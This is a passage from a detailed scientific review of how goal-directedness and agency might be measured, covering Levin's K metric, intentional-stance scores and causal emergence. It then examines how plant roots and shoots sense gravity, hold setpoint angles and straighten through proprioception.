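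If each genetic change helped on its own, a blind searcher would need only 2,700 single trials, and 100,000 cells could run them all in one 30-hour cycle. The top row of the table is Chis-Ciure and Levin's calculation, and the other rows, added for this report, repeat it with different numbers of genes.

| Genes that must change together | Time for blind search | K |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 190 billion billion years | 21 |
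| 5 | 41 million years | 8.6 |
| 3 | 112 years | 3.0 |
| 2 | 46 days | 0.1 |
| 1 | 30 hours | −1.5 |

The worm's 37 days include growing a new head, while the time for the blind search covers only finding the right genes, so the negative value does not mean the worm did worse than chance. The comparison breaks Chis-Ciure and Levin's own rule that the same work must be counted for both. The mismatch hardly matters when the blind search takes longer than the age of the universe, but it matters a great deal in the bottom two rows.

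Some of the evidence they report favours the lower rows. Drugs that block either calcium or chloride channels prevent barium from destroying the head. So a single kind of change can protect the worm, although several genes may help make one kind of channel. Growing a new head in barium might still require other changes.

Chis-Ciure and Levin could reasonably reply that the worm's ability to tell when it is getting closer is part of its intelligence, since a blind searcher by definition lacks that ability. But then almost any process that keeps what works would score highly, including simple trial and error. A K of 21 rules out random testing of sets of ten genes, but nobody had proposed that the worm searched that way.

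They anticipate the objection that organisms obviously do better than blind search. They reply that K measures the advantage, so people can compare it between species and prove claims about it wrong. This works when the comparisons share a null model, but the amoeba and the flatworm have different ones. Most of the gap between their K values, 2 and 21, comes from the difference between wandering across a dish and guessing sets of ten genes.

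Chis-Ciure and Levin want to place amoebas, flatworms and the vertebrate cortex on the same scale. Yet they accept that, for a small piece of cortex, the random walk could run through the strengths of connections, the firing rates of cells or the timing of individual spikes. Each choice changes the number of possible states by orders of magnitude, which raises or lowers K by a constant amount. They see it as a virtue of K that researchers have to state such choices to use it. They have a point, since others can check what happens without their assumption about ten genes only because they stated it.

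### Adding an obstacle

Chis-Ciure and Levin define intelligence as the capacity to search effectively "despite unforeseen obstacles". In their problem space, an obstacle is an extra set of forbidden moves, which the system discovers only when they come within its horizon. But calculating K does not require an obstacle, and in their amoeba example nothing blocks the path to the food. Barium is more like an obstacle, since it destroys the worm's ordinary head, but Chis-Ciure and Levin give no K for the same worms regrowing a head in plain water.

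To measure agency in Levin's sense, an experimenter would need to calculate K, add an unexpected obstacle, and calculate K again. Suppose an amoeba takes 600 seconds to reach its food and a random walker takes 15,000, so K is 1.4. The experimenter then puts up a wall that doubles the random walker's time to 30,000 seconds. If the amoeba now reaches the food in 1,200 seconds, K is still 1.4. If it takes 12,000 seconds, K falls to 0.4.

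If the amoeba presses against the wall forever, like James's iron filings, it never arrives, whereas a random walker eventually gets round the wall, so K falls without limit. A system can therefore have a high K on open ground and do worse than chance behind a wall, so a single value of K cannot measure agency. An experimenter would have to try several obstacles, preferably ones the system's ancestors never met.

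The null model is useful here because it shows how much harder the obstacle has made the task. It adds nothing when comparing two systems with the same task and the same null model, because the null model's time cancels out. Someone comparing two roots in identical soil could compare their times directly.

K also measures only one resource at a time. Both published examples count seconds, although Chis-Ciure and Levin say K could equally measure energy. *A Matter of Time* (2026) proposes a score for how much skill a system gains relative to the data, energy, development and time it uses. The score also accounts for how well the system stays alive while it learns. Researchers would fix the weight of each resource before the experiment and publish the separate amounts beside the score, so that readers could check whether the result was an artefact of the weights.

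*Toward a Physical Theory of Intelligence* (2026) divides the useful work a system does by the amount of information it processes irreversibly. Someone outside the system has to specify the goal that makes the work useful. K has the same limitation, because a researcher must choose the goal states before calculating it. With other measures, researchers look for evidence of the goal in the system's behaviour.

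### Returning to an attractor

An attractor is a state, or a repeating pattern of states, that a system settles into from many starting points, which together form its basin. Heylighen (2022), in *The Meaning and Origin of Goal-Directedness*, defines a goal as an attractor that is far from equilibrium, meaning the system needs a continuing flow of energy or matter to stay there. The system returns to the attractor after any disturbance that leaves it inside the basin. A ball at the bottom of a bowl has no goal under this definition, because it rests at equilibrium.

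This definition explains persistence well and needs no mind or mysterious force. It also covers things that few people would credit with goals, such as a candle flame, which is far from equilibrium and returns to its usual shape after a light draught.

To move from a definition of agency towards a measure, researchers can disturb a system and record how it recovers. Cool, Hartl and colleagues did this in *Agnosiophobia in a virtual agent* (2026), using four moving patterns in Lenia, a computer simulation in which simple local rules can produce shapes that hold together as they travel. They took 5,400 snapshots of each pattern to find out how much it normally varies. They then blanked out small regions so that the pattern received no information from them, and measured how much its shape was distorted and how long it took to return to its normal range.

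One pattern usually died soon after it met a blank region, while another turned away and kept its shape. After every large turn, the pattern stayed distorted for a long time before it recovered, so the disturbances that most changed a pattern's course also brought it close to breaking up.

A researcher using this method needs to know the system's normal range and be able to disturb it many times. The results show how well the system recovers from particular disturbances, which is a good measure of persistence, but not whether it could reach the same state by other means if its usual route were closed. Cool and colleagues leave open how to turn the shape of a basin into a measure of goal-directedness.

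### Predicting behaviour from a goal

Dennett's intentional stance suggests another approach: checking whether a description in terms of goals predicts behaviour better than some alternative. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) uses a mechanical description as the alternative. It describes a device by a rule that turns inputs into outputs, and an agent by the goal it pursues. The method starts with equal odds that a system is an agent or a device, then uses Bayes' rule to update them from the system's behaviour, which gives a probability that it is an agent.

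A falling stone is easier to describe by physics than by a goal. Someone who says that the stone wants to reach the ground still has to explain why it follows a parabola, which Newton's laws predict directly. A thermostat is a borderline case, because the rule "heat when the room is too cold" and the goal "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple. A neural network that plays the board game Go is easier to describe by its goal of winning than by a long list of numerical weights.

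They tested the method on a triangle moving through a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The balloons were the possible goals, and the possible mechanical rules could use only the triangle's last move and whatever was in the square ahead. When the triangle ran in circles, the method classed it as a device. It did the same when the triangle followed the walls, because a rule to turn right at a wall was enough to predict its path.

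When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, the odds that it was an agent were about 900 to 1. On another run, it took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon when 36 would have been enough, and the odds were nearly 100,000 to 1. The clumsier route gave stronger evidence because it was long and hard to explain by simple reactions. The odds therefore show how confident an observer should be that the triangle has a goal, not how good it is at reaching one.

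The answer also depends on which descriptions the observer allows. In one run, the triangle headed for the magenta balloon and then turned toward the green one. The method classed it as an agent if the model let agents change their goals, and as a device if it did not. The method had only these two categories, so it gave a triangle that moved at random for 100 steps a 92% probability of being a device.

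*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) uses the intentional stance to get a graded score. In its example, a mouse has cheese either to its left or to its right and moves toward it 80% of the time. The paper considers models that pursue the cheese with different degrees of reliability and are otherwise as random as possible. It then compares how well the best of these models predicts the mouse's movements with how well a coin toss does.

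The best model also moves toward the cheese 80% of the time. The average natural logarithm of the probability it gives to the mouse's actual move is −0.50, compared with −0.69 for the coin toss. The difference, 0.19, is the mouse's score. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for a single choice between two options.

A system scores zero if it acts at random or cannot affect the goal. Easier goals give lower scores. When MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the area that counted as success in a simulated grid, the score of the best route fell. Success is weaker evidence of a goal when many other routes would also have succeeded. A mouse that always ran away from the cheese would score 0.69 too, because its failure would be just as unlikely to be an accident. MacDermott and colleagues suggest adding a minus sign to distinguish avoiding the cheese from seeking it.

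This score doesn't solve the problem of the stone, because its null model is chance rather than a mechanical rule. If someone treated the stone's direction of movement as a choice, a stone that always fell would get the highest possible score for the goal of being low down. Orseau and colleagues avoid this by allowing for Newton's laws as an alternative explanation of the fall.

The score of MacDermott and colleagues is also hard to apply outside a simulation. The researcher needs to know what would have happened if the system had acted differently, which recordings of its behaviour don't show. The score also depends on which variables the researcher chooses. Any fully predictable system gets the top score for the goal of doing exactly what it does, and a system may get a low score because the researcher didn't measure what it was pursuing. Two almost identical systems can get very different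 scores if one early difference takes them into different surroundings.

### Causal emergence

Measures of causal emergence compare descriptions of a system at different scales. Suppose a system has four states, A, B, C and D. From A, B or C it jumps at random to one of those three, and from D it always stays at D. If an experimenter puts the system into each state equally often, the present state gives 0.81 bits of information about the next one. If the experimenter treats A, B and C as a single state and puts the system into each of the two resulting states equally often, the present state fully predicts the next one and gives 1 bit. The coarser description therefore contains more information about what causes what.

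Chis-Ciure and Levin mention causal emergence among the features that brains share with other tissues. It is relevant to Levin's idea of agents inside agents because it gives a reason to treat a group of cells as a unit. But researchers can calculate it only if they know in detail how the small-scale states follow one another, and they have to choose how to group those states. Causal emergence also doesn't involve a goal, since the system with four states shows it without pursuing one.

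### Can anyone measure goals objectively?

All these measures depend on choices by the researcher. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. In their view, a score measures only how well a system fits the model a researcher chose for it.

Part of their argument is that goals can be more or less specific. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or anything that ends its hunger. A tennis player may want to win, or to win by a certain margin. There is no general way to list all the possible goals, and a researcher who tests a different goal may get a different score.

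They also object that the model MacDermott and colleagues use has only one agent. If two mice compete for the cheese, each mouse's best move depends on what the other will do. The calculation then has to include each mouse's expectations about the other, and quickly becomes too large to carry out.

Looking inside a system may not reveal its goals. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two tasks, then tested whether another program could identify the task from a network's weights. The program did no better than chance. They take this as evidence that goals have no distinctive internal structure, because many different arrangements can serve the same goal. The experiment only weakly supports such a general claim because, as they admit, the program may have been the wrong kind to find the pattern.

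*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) argues more broadly that an observer has to decide where a system ends and its surroundings begin, and which events count as its own actions, before attributing agency to it. The paper treats these choices as arbitrary. According to *Agency in Physics* (2020), agency is partly a way of describing events that leaves out some of their physical causes. When physicists say that a gas heats up if we compress it, they treat the compression as a free choice and ignore whatever caused it.

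These arguments show that a score for agency is always relative to a model, but it is not a matter of opinion. Speed is also relative. A passenger walking along a train has one speed relative to the carriage and another relative to the track, and anyone can check either figure. Likewise, anyone who accepts Chis-Ciure and Levin's null model for the amoeba can check their K, and may find that they set the cell's speed too high.

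The comparison with speed has a limit. Physicists have an exact rule for converting a speed relative to the train into a speed relative to the track, but nobody has a rule for converting K from one null model to another. Two researchers who choose different null models may therefore be unable to reconcile their results. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that the measures can be useful if researchers state their assumptions and use the measures only in suitable settings.

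Experiments can also settle some disputes about which goal a system has. If a mouse wants one particular piece of cheese, it should lose interest when someone swaps that piece for another, but if it wants any cheese, it should stay interested. Researchers can distinguish two proposed goals whenever those goals would produce different behaviour in a situation that can be created. MacDermott and colleagues likewise suggest that changing a system's circumstances could distinguish its real goals from ones that only happen to fit its past behaviour.

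Samengo gives an example where the goal depends entirely on where the observer draws the boundary, but the claim about it can still be tested. A gas fills two chambers, and a tiny demon at a door between them lets molecules pass from right to left but never back. An observer who sees only the gas may conclude that it wants to be in the left chamber, and this predicts its behaviour well. But if the demon is away every weekend, the prediction fails each Saturday, and the observer has to find a better model.

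## How do roots and shoots find and hold their direction?

Roots are easier to test this way than mice, because a researcher can measure a root's angle from a photograph and change that angle by turning the plant. Botanists also know much of what happens inside a root as it bends, so they can look for the signal that links the error in its angle to the correction.

### How a root turns

A root senses gravity in the columella, the core of the root cap. Each sensing cell there contains several statoliths, which rest on the end of the cell nearest the root tip while the root points down. If someone lays the root on its side, the statoliths sink within about five minutes onto the side wall that is now at the bottom.

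The cell then moves some of its PIN proteins, which carry auxin out through the membrane, to its new lower side. More auxin leaves through that side and builds up along the underside of the root, where it makes the cells lengthen more slowly. The upper side grows faster, so the tip bends down.

The review *Light and gravity signals synergize in modulating plant development* (2014) explains that shoots sense gravity in a different tissue from roots, a single layer of cells around the veins. But like roots, they move PIN proteins and gather auxin on their lower side, according to *Revealing the hierarchy of processes and time-scales that control the tropic response* (2019). In a shoot, auxin makes cells lengthen faster, so the shoot bends up. Root and shoot have opposite set points because their cells respond in opposite ways to the same hormone.

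In *Angle dependence as a unifying feature of root graviresponse modules*, Roychoudhry, Sageman-Furnas and colleagues (2025) tested whether a bigger error in a root's direction produces a bigger correction. They turned seedlings of *Arabidopsis*, a small weed that serves as the standard laboratory plant, by 30, 60, 90, 120, 150 or 170 degrees, with more than 76 seedlings at each angle, and photographed them every half hour for six hours. The roots bent faster the further they were from vertical, up to about 120 degrees, and more slowly beyond that.

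The same pattern appeared at each earlier step. The share of the side wall that the statoliths touched increased up to 135 degrees and fell at 150, because many of them land on the end wall when the cell is nearly inverted. Two of the PIN proteins shifted further after larger turns, PIN3 even at small angles and PIN7 only above 60 degrees. Mutants without PIN7 bent normally up to 60 degrees and poorly beyond it, which is consistent with this. The difference in auxin between the two sides was measurable after a turn of 30 degrees and grew with the angle up to 120, the largest at which Roychoudhry and colleagues measured it.

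A root pointing straight up has the largest possible directional error, but its statoliths settle no more on one side than the other. This may be one reason so few of the upward-pointing embryo roots that Trewavas describes ever grew downward.

Roychoudhry and colleagues also used a mutant, *pgm1*, that makes no starch, so its statoliths are too light to settle. Fifteen minutes after a turn, the statoliths had not settled and the PIN proteins had not shifted. Earlier studies had found that the mutant's roots still bend toward gravity, but no faster after a large turn than after a small one, whereas normal roots bend faster the further they are turned. So roots have another way to sense gravity, but statoliths make the speed of the correction depend on the size of the error.

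An earlier study gave reason to doubt that roots correct their course continuously. In 2012, Band and colleagues published a model together with measurements of auxin in roots turned by 90 degrees. The auxin moved to the lower side within minutes, but the difference between the sides had disappeared by the time the tip was 40 degrees below horizontal, with 50 degrees still to turn. The root seemed to finish the turn without further guidance, much as a frog completes its strike at a fly in the scheme of Rosenblueth and colleagues.

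The 2025 results make this less likely, since a root turned by only 30 degrees develops a difference in auxin. Roychoudhry and colleagues suggest that what Band's group saw depended on the time since the turn as well as the angle. If so, a root 30 degrees from vertical may behave differently just after being turned to that angle than while bending back from 90 degrees. In experiments that support this, a machine keeps rotating the seedling so that the root tip stays at one angle as it bends. The roots keep bending at a steady rate, and their response no longer peaks so far beyond 90 degrees.

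### Holding a slanted angle

Most roots grow at a slant rather than straight down. Side roots spread outward, which gives the plant access to more soil. A slanted root might be maintaining its angle, or it might just bend too weakly to reach vertical. The gravitropic setpoint angle is the angle to gravity that a root or shoot maintains and returns to after displacement.

To test whether a root has a slanted set point, an experimenter has to move it both above and below its usual angle. Any root that responds to gravity will bend down after being raised, but only a root with a slanted set point will bend up after being lowered.

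*Antigravitropic PIN polarization maintains non-vertical growth in lateral roots* (2023) shows how *Arabidopsis* side roots bend up or down to return to their usual slant. In roots growing at that slant, auxin levels and cell lengths were the same on both sides. In roots bending down, cells on the lower side were shorter than those on the upper side. In roots bending up, cells on the lower side were longer than those on the upper side, and longer than those in undisturbed roots. Cells on the upper side were about the same length whichever way the root bent. The root therefore corrects errors in both directions by slowing or speeding growth on its lower side.

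In *Roots of wheat and rice maintain gravitropic setpoint angles*, Stemp-Walsh, Kaye and colleagues (2026) tested whether cereals do the same. They grew seedlings upright, with roots fanning out to left and right, then turned each plant by 30 degrees. This lifted the roots on one side above their usual angle and lowered those on the other. They left out roots that had started within 30 degrees of vertical, because the turn would have carried them past vertical.

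| Roots | After being lifted | After being lowered |
|---|---|---|
| Wheat, first roots from the seed | Back at the original angle within 24 hours | Bent up, but still too steep at 24 hours |
| Rice, roots from the base of the stem | Bent down toward the original angle | Bent up, more slowly |
| Wheat, side roots | Returned | Returned or nearly so, more slowly |
| Rice, side roots | Moved only slightly and had not returned by 48 hours | Little change at 24 hours, closer after 36, with wide variation |

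The upward returns are the important ones, and most were slow or incomplete. Part of the reason may be that the angle the roots were returning to was itself changing. Stemp-Walsh and colleagues found that the roots of undisturbed wheat plants become steeper with age. A lowered root would then need to rise less than its original angle suggests, and a lifted root would get part of its downward turn from ageing. Wheat side roots reached their old angle within about 12 hours and then kept getting steeper.

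The upward bending is good evidence that wheat roots and the main rice roots have slanted set points, since neither gravity nor ageing would lift them. The evidence for rice side roots is poor. Those that had been lifted stayed near their new angle, as they would if they had no set point. They may be returning very slowly, but a slow return and a weak one would look the same in this experiment.

A second experiment used a clinostat, a mount that slowly rotates a plant so that gravity pulls on it from every side in turn. After six hours, the slanted roots of both species had curved outward and upward, and rice side roots had curved the most. A root steered only by gravity should have grown straight, because the pull no longer had a constant direction.

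Stemp-Walsh and colleagues explain this by an antigravitropic offset, a tendency to bend outward that normally balances the tendency to bend down. The clinostat removes the downward tendency, leaving only the outward one. Rice side roots may behave so differently from the rest because their offset is unusually strong or their response to gravity is unusually weak. The main root of *Arabidopsis*, which grows straight down, does not curve on a clinostat. The first root of wheat did curve, although it had looked vertical. Field studies suggest that it grows at a slight slant in soil.

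On this account, the set point is the angle at which two opposing tendencies cancel out. The root need not contain anything that represents this angle the way the number on a thermostat's dial represents a temperature. The account therefore gives little support to Okasha's suggestion that goal-directed systems share an internal state representing the goal, unless the strength of the offset counts as such a state.

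### Changing the setting

Stemp-Walsh and colleagues also added auxin to the water in which seedlings grew. The first roots of wheat and the main roots of rice grew more steeply than in untreated plants, and raising the concentration from 100 to 200 nanomolar made no significant further difference. Rice side roots grew more steeply at both concentrations. Wheat side roots responded more strongly than any others, but at 200 nanomolar they became shallower.

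Adding auxin resembles turning the dial on a thermostat. The experimenter changes one general condition, and the root settles at a different angle. The added auxin surrounds the root evenly, so it provides no information about which way is down. The root still finds its direction by sensing gravity and bends through its own growth. This would place the root beside the thermostat in Levin's ranking by persuadability.

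The resemblance is incomplete, because Stemp-Walsh and colleagues did not turn the treated plants. A steeper root might have a new set point, or the auxin might have disturbed its growth in some other way. To tell which, experimenters would need to turn treated roots both up and down and see whether they return to the steeper angle, much as others tested two-headed flatworms by cutting them again in plain water. An earlier barley study comes closer to this test. It found that roots treated with auxin and turned 90 degrees grew more steeply, but a turn that large tests only downward bending. The wheat side roots also fit the comparison poorly, because turning up a thermostat does not start to cool the room past a certain point.

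Plants also change the setting themselves. Roychoudhry, Kieffer and colleagues reported in *The developmental and environmental regulation of gravitropic setpoint angle* (2017) that *Arabidopsis* side roots grew at a shallower angle when nitrate was scarce and more steeply when phosphate was scarce. Both changes depended on the plant's response to auxin.

A plant that adjusts the set point for its root angle isn't necessarily serving a larger goal, such as finding food. Crop scientists generally expect steep roots to be better at capturing nitrogen, which tends to wash down through soil, and shallow roots to be better at capturing phosphorus, which stays near the surface. Maize in nitrogen-poor fields does grow steeper roots, and certain bean roots grow shallower when phosphate is low. But *Arabidopsis* roots grow shallower when nitrogen is low and steeper when phosphate is low. To demonstrate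 a larger goal, an experimenter would also have to show that the new angle brings in more of the missing nutrient.

### Why a shoot has to sense its own curve

A root senses gravity at its tip, but a shoot senses it all along its growing part, which can make the shoot bend too far. Suppose someone clamps the base of a straight shoot at a slant, and each short piece of the shoot bends upward for as long as it leans. Each piece that bends also turns the tip above it. When the tip becomes vertical, the lower pieces are still leaning, so they keep bending and carry the tip past the vertical.

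In *Unifying model of shoot gravitropism reveals proprioception as a central feature* (2013), Renaud Bastien and colleagues put forward an equation that avoids this:

rate of change of C = −(β × sin A) − (γ × C)

It applies separately to each point along the shoot, and its terms are as follows:

- A is the tilt at that point, measured from the vertical.
- C is the curvature there, meaning how much the tilt changes per centimetre along the shoot. It is negative where the shoot becomes more upright toward the tip.
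- β (beta) is the sensitivity to tilt. A larger β means faster bending toward the vertical.
- γ (gamma) is the sensitivity to curvature. A larger γ means faster straightening.

The first term describes how any tilted part of the shoot bends upward. The second describes how any curved part straightens, whatever its tilt. To straighten, each part must somehow sense how curved it is. Botanists call this proprioception, after people's sense of where their limbs are. Nobody knows exactly how plants do it, though the protein skeleton inside the cells is probably involved.

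*Analytical Solution of the Proprio-Graviceptive equation for shoot gravitropism of plants* (Bastien, Moulia and colleagues, 2012) solves the equation for small tilts, where sin A is nearly equal to A in radians. It first sets γ to zero, so that the shoot senses only tilt. In this solution, a tip that starts 30 degrees from vertical swings about 12 degrees past it, then back to 9 degrees on the original side, then past vertical again. If the tip takes four hours to first reach vertical, it reaches its furthest point on the other side about six hours later. The swings slowly get smaller, but the shoot never settles into a fixed shape, because its clamped base always leans and the curve just above the base keeps getting tighter.

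With proprioception, the shoot can come to rest. It does so when the two terms cancel at every point:

β × A = −γ × C

Since C is the change in tilt per unit of length, this means that the tilt shrinks by the same proportion with each centimetre toward the tip, at a rate of β/γ. Anything that shrinks in this way follows an exponential curve. If s is the distance from the base, then

tilt at s = base tilt × exp(−β × s / γ)

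At the tip, s equals L, the length of the part that can bend. Bastien and colleagues combined the three quantities into a single number, B = β × L / γ, which gives

tip tilt = base tilt × exp(−B)

If a shoot's base is tilted 30 degrees, its tip ends about 11 degrees from vertical when B is 1 and about 1.5 degrees when B is 3. B has no units, so researchers can use it to compare a seedling with a tree.

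The result also shows how far a shoot meets the two criteria for having a goal, persistence and plasticity. The shoot is clearly persistent, because it returns to the same resting shape after a push. It is only approximately plastic while its base is clamped. When B is 1, base tilts of 20 and 40 degrees leave the tip at about 7 and 15 degrees, so the end state still depends heavily on the start. When B is 3, the same tilts leave the tip at about 1 and 2 degrees.

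A very low B leaves the shoot leaning. A larger B brings the tip closer to vertical, but also brings the shoot closer to the case with no proprioception, in which the tip overshoots. The final posture is a compromise between being upright and being straight. Each part of the shoot responds only to its own tilt and curvature, so no part needs information about the overall shape.

### How well the equation fits

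Bastien and colleagues compared the equation with the movements of 11 species of flowering plant. *A unifying modeling of plant shoot gravitropism with an explicit account* (2014), a later paper on the same experiments, lists the species. The researchers clamped plants of nine species horizontally in the dark: 30 wheat seedlings, 15 *Arabidopsis* stems, and five plants each of bean, sunflower, pea, tomato, chilli, raspberry and carnation. Data for the other two species, poplar and a type of balsam, came from older recordings.

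The organs differed in length by a factor of about a hundred, but they all bent upward and then straightened from the tip down. An equation that included only tilt could not reproduce the straightening. Researchers can estimate B from a shoot's final shape, and the same value also accounts for the timing of the movement. This makes the fit more convincing than if they had fitted shape and timing with separate numbers.

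The basic equation leaves out the shoot's growth in length. When a curved piece of stem lengthens evenly, its two ends point further apart, so growth alone can tip a shoot off course. The 2014 paper concludes that a shoot can control its posture only if it straightens faster than it grows. If a stem lengthens by 2% an hour, proprioception has to remove more than 2% of its curvature an hour. The plants in the study did this easily enough that the researchers could ignore growth. An abstract by some of the same researchers, *Proprioception as a key control of gravitropic mouvements and plant posture*, suggests that natural selection tuned the sensitivity to curvature for this purpose.

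Roots seem to need proprioception too. In *A quantitative model for spatio-temporal dynamics of root gravitropism* (2023), Porat, Rivière and Meroz could not describe the bending of *Arabidopsis* roots without it. They also found that, for small angles, their equation has the same form as that of a damped oscillator, such as a ball rolling to rest in a bowl. Someone who had only a graph of the angle over time might therefore be unable to tell whether it showed a root or a ball.

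### Catching a tree in the act of straightening

For a decade, the evidence for proprioception was mostly that the equation did not work without it. But a bent stem might also straighten passively, like a bent ruler when released. As one side of the stem pulls it upward, the tissue inside stores elastic energy, which could spring the stem back once the pull weakens.

In *Proprioception drives tension wood formation for autotropic straightening and postural control*, Caulus, Hartmann and colleagues (2026) used young poplars about 26 centimetres tall to separate the two explanations. Woody stems bend by growing tension wood on one side, and this wood contracts as it forms, pulling the stem toward that side. Because wood forms in layers, a cross-section shows which way the tree was pulling and when.

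Researchers laid poplars on their sides inside spheres lit evenly from all directions, so that light could not steer their growth. The stems began to curve upward. After 10 to 12 days, when a mark on the stem had come within 50 degrees of vertical, the researchers began rotating the trees twice a minute on a clinostat. Gravity no longer pulled on the trees from a constant direction, and the curved stems became almost straight over the next 20 to 30 days. They did not turn back toward the vertical, which they could no longer detect.

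The cross-sections showed a crescent of tension wood on the upper side, formed while the stem was curving up. After the clinostat started, a second crescent formed on the opposite side, where it would pull the stem straight. A stem that was only springing back would not need to grow new wood. The tension wood also switched sides in trees that never went on the clinostat, in a part of the stem that was straightening as it neared the vertical. This is strong evidence that the trees straighten actively, at least in their woody parts. The experiment did not cover the soft growing zone near the tip.

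When gravity sensing is disabled, only the second term of the equation remains, so curvature should decline exponentially. It did, which let Caulus and colleagues measure γ directly. They estimated B for poplar at 2.17, enough to bring the tip of a stem with a base tilt of 30 degrees to within about 3.4 degrees of vertical.

The equation made one wrong prediction, that a stem would start to straighten as soon as the clinostat started. The poplars kept curving upward for days. Caulus and colleagues think that auxin moves too quickly to explain this delay and that the time needed to make new wood probably accounts for much of it. A tree is therefore correcting partly for an error from days earlier.

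### Tilt or weight?

The obvious physical explanation for the term β × sin A is that a statolith presses sideways on the wall of a tilted cell with a force equal to its weight times the sine of the tilt. Textbooks therefore described the sensing cells as measuring force. If they did, a shoot should respond more strongly when gravity is stronger.

Chauvet, Pouliquen and colleagues (2016) tested this in *Inclination not force is sensed by plants during shoot gravitropism* by growing seedlings on a spinning table. The spin adds an outward pull to gravity, and together they act like a stronger, slanted gravity. The researchers measured each shoot's tilt from the direction of this combined pull and allowed for differences in thickness and growth rate.

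Wheat shoots responded just as strongly at 2.5 times normal gravity as at normal gravity, whatever their tilt. The responses of lentil, sunflower and *Arabidopsis* shoots also didn't depend on the strength of gravity, up to three times normal. To test weaker pulls, the researchers put a clinostat on the spinning table to cancel the Earth's gravity and leave only the pull of the spin. Wheat again responded equally at all strengths, down to a tenth of normal gravity.

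At 2.5 times normal gravity, a ball in a bowl would roll back to the bottom in less than two-thirds of the usual time, but the shoot turns no faster. This supports the claim that the plant uses gravity as a signal, and it is the clearest measured difference between the seedling and the ball.

*A new scenario for gravity detection in plants* (2017) calls this the position sensor hypothesis, in which the cell responds to where the statoliths lie rather than how hard they press. Stronger gravity makes them settle sooner but in the same place. Older experiments found that the strength of gravity did matter, perhaps because they used very brief tilts and the statoliths did not have time to finish moving.

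A position sensor is useful to a plant in the wind. Gusts and rain can briefly accelerate a shoot at up to three times the strength of gravity, and a force sensor would register each jolt as a tilt. The balance organs in the human ear, which sense force, cannot by themselves distinguish a tilt from an acceleration.

*Gravity Signaling in Flowering Plant Roots* (2020) describes how statoliths keep jostling and flow almost like a liquid, even when the cell is only slightly tilted. Dry grains in a tilted box stay put until the slope is steep enough, so a sensor that worked like them should miss small tilts. According to the review, it is reasonable to suppose that roots also sense tilt rather than force, but the spinning-table experiments used only shoots. Roychoudhry and colleagues found that PIN proteins shift in proportion to the area of wall the statoliths touch, which also suggests that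 roots sense tilt, although they did not vary the strength of gravity.

### Between light and gravity

Outdoors, a shoot also bends toward light, which may come from a different direction than straight up. Bastien, Douady and Moulia (2015), in *A Unified Model of Shoot Tropism in Plants*, added this to the equation as a third term. If the light comes from an angle P to the vertical, and ν (nu) is the shoot's sensitivity to light, then for small angles

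rate of change of C = −(β × A) − ν × (A − P) − (γ × C)

A straight shoot has no curvature, so it can rest only where the first two terms cancel. This happens at

A = P × ν / (β + ν)

The shoot settles at an average of the light's direction and the vertical, weighted by its sensitivity to light and to gravity. If the light comes from 60 degrees off the vertical and the shoot is equally sensitive to both, it settles at 30 degrees. If it is twice as sensitive to light, it settles at 40 degrees. In the dark, it responds only to gravity and grows straight up.

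Bastien and colleagues checked the model against two detailed sets of measurements on oat seedlings, which lean further toward a brighter light. The model agreed well with both once they let the sensitivity to light increase with brightness according to a power law. In these seedlings the tip senses the light, as Darwin found by covering different parts of similar shoots, and a signal then travels down to the parts that bend. The model has one version for this arrangement and another for that of *Arabidopsis* seedlings, whose light sensors are spread along the stem.

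The same method could in principle describe slanted branches, by replacing the tilt A with the difference between A and the branch's setpoint angle. As of 2015, nobody had tested the equation on organs that do not grow vertically.

Because of this compromise, a shoot's goal is better described as holding an angle that depends on the light. The shoot returns to that angle after a push for as long as the light stays the same. "Pointing up" describes only its behaviour in the dark, and "pointing at the light" describes neither that nor the compromise exactly. The shoot does not have to decide between light and gravity to reach its angle. Both change the distribution of auxin, and their effects on growth appear to add up.

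## Can plants get round obstacles, choose, anticipate or learn?

A shoot that balances its responses to light and gravity does little more than a thermostat with two sensors could. Getting round obstacles, choosing between alternatives, anticipating events and learning would each take more. Researchers have claimed that plants can do all four, with the best evidence for getting round obstacles and the weakest for learning. A fairly simple mechanism might explain each behaviour, and the experiments differ in how well they rule it out.

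### Getting round a barrier

When a root growing downward meets a flat stone, it bends in two places to form a shallow S. The tip rests against the stone at a slant and slides along it as the root grows.

*Auxin guides roots to avoid obstacles during gravitropic growth* (Zhang and Friml, 2019) describes experiments on *Arabidopsis* by H.-J. Lee and colleagues which show that the root does more in its first bend than buckle like a drinking straw pushed against a table. The root bends within 20 minutes of touching the barrier, and auxin becomes unevenly distributed across it, much as it does when a root is turned on its side. This uneven distribution depends on the PIN proteins that carry auxin, and blocking calcium signals inside the root prevents it. But the first bend forms further from the tip than a bend toward gravity does. As of 2019, nobody knew which part of the root senses the touch,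 or how the touch changes the flow of auxin.

A root could slide along a barrier without a plan to get round it. In *Conditions for the emergence of circumnutations in plant roots*, Loshchilov, Del Dottore and colleagues (2021) simulated a root with two signals. The gravity signal bends the tip down, and gets stronger the further the tip is from vertical. The touch signal bends the tip away from the barrier, and is strongest when the tip meets the barrier head-on. When the root was equally sensitive to both, its tip slid along a horizontal barrier at about 45 degrees to it. The root also formed the S shape without being programmed to.

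The figure of 45 degrees follows from the rules of the simulation. If both signals change in proportion to the angle, they cancel when

angle to the barrier = 90° × gravity weight / (gravity weight + touch weight)

With equal weights, this gives 45 degrees. With a gravity weight of 0.1 and a touch weight of 0.9, it gives 9 degrees, so the root lies almost flat. The simulated roots also lay flatter when their sensitivity to gravity was low. The same kind of weighted average sets a shoot's angle between light and gravity.

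The touch signal stops at the edge of the barrier, and gravity alone should then turn the root down again. Jin, Aufrecht and colleagues (2020), in *Modeling root system growth around obstacles*, watched wheat roots do this in transparent gel. They placed each seed 20 millimetres above the centre of a barrier 20 millimetres long, which was either horizontal or sloped at 30 or 45 degrees, and photographed the roots every two hours. The roots' growth did not slow after they touched the barrier. They turned to follow its surface and gradually returned to nearly vertical once past the edge.

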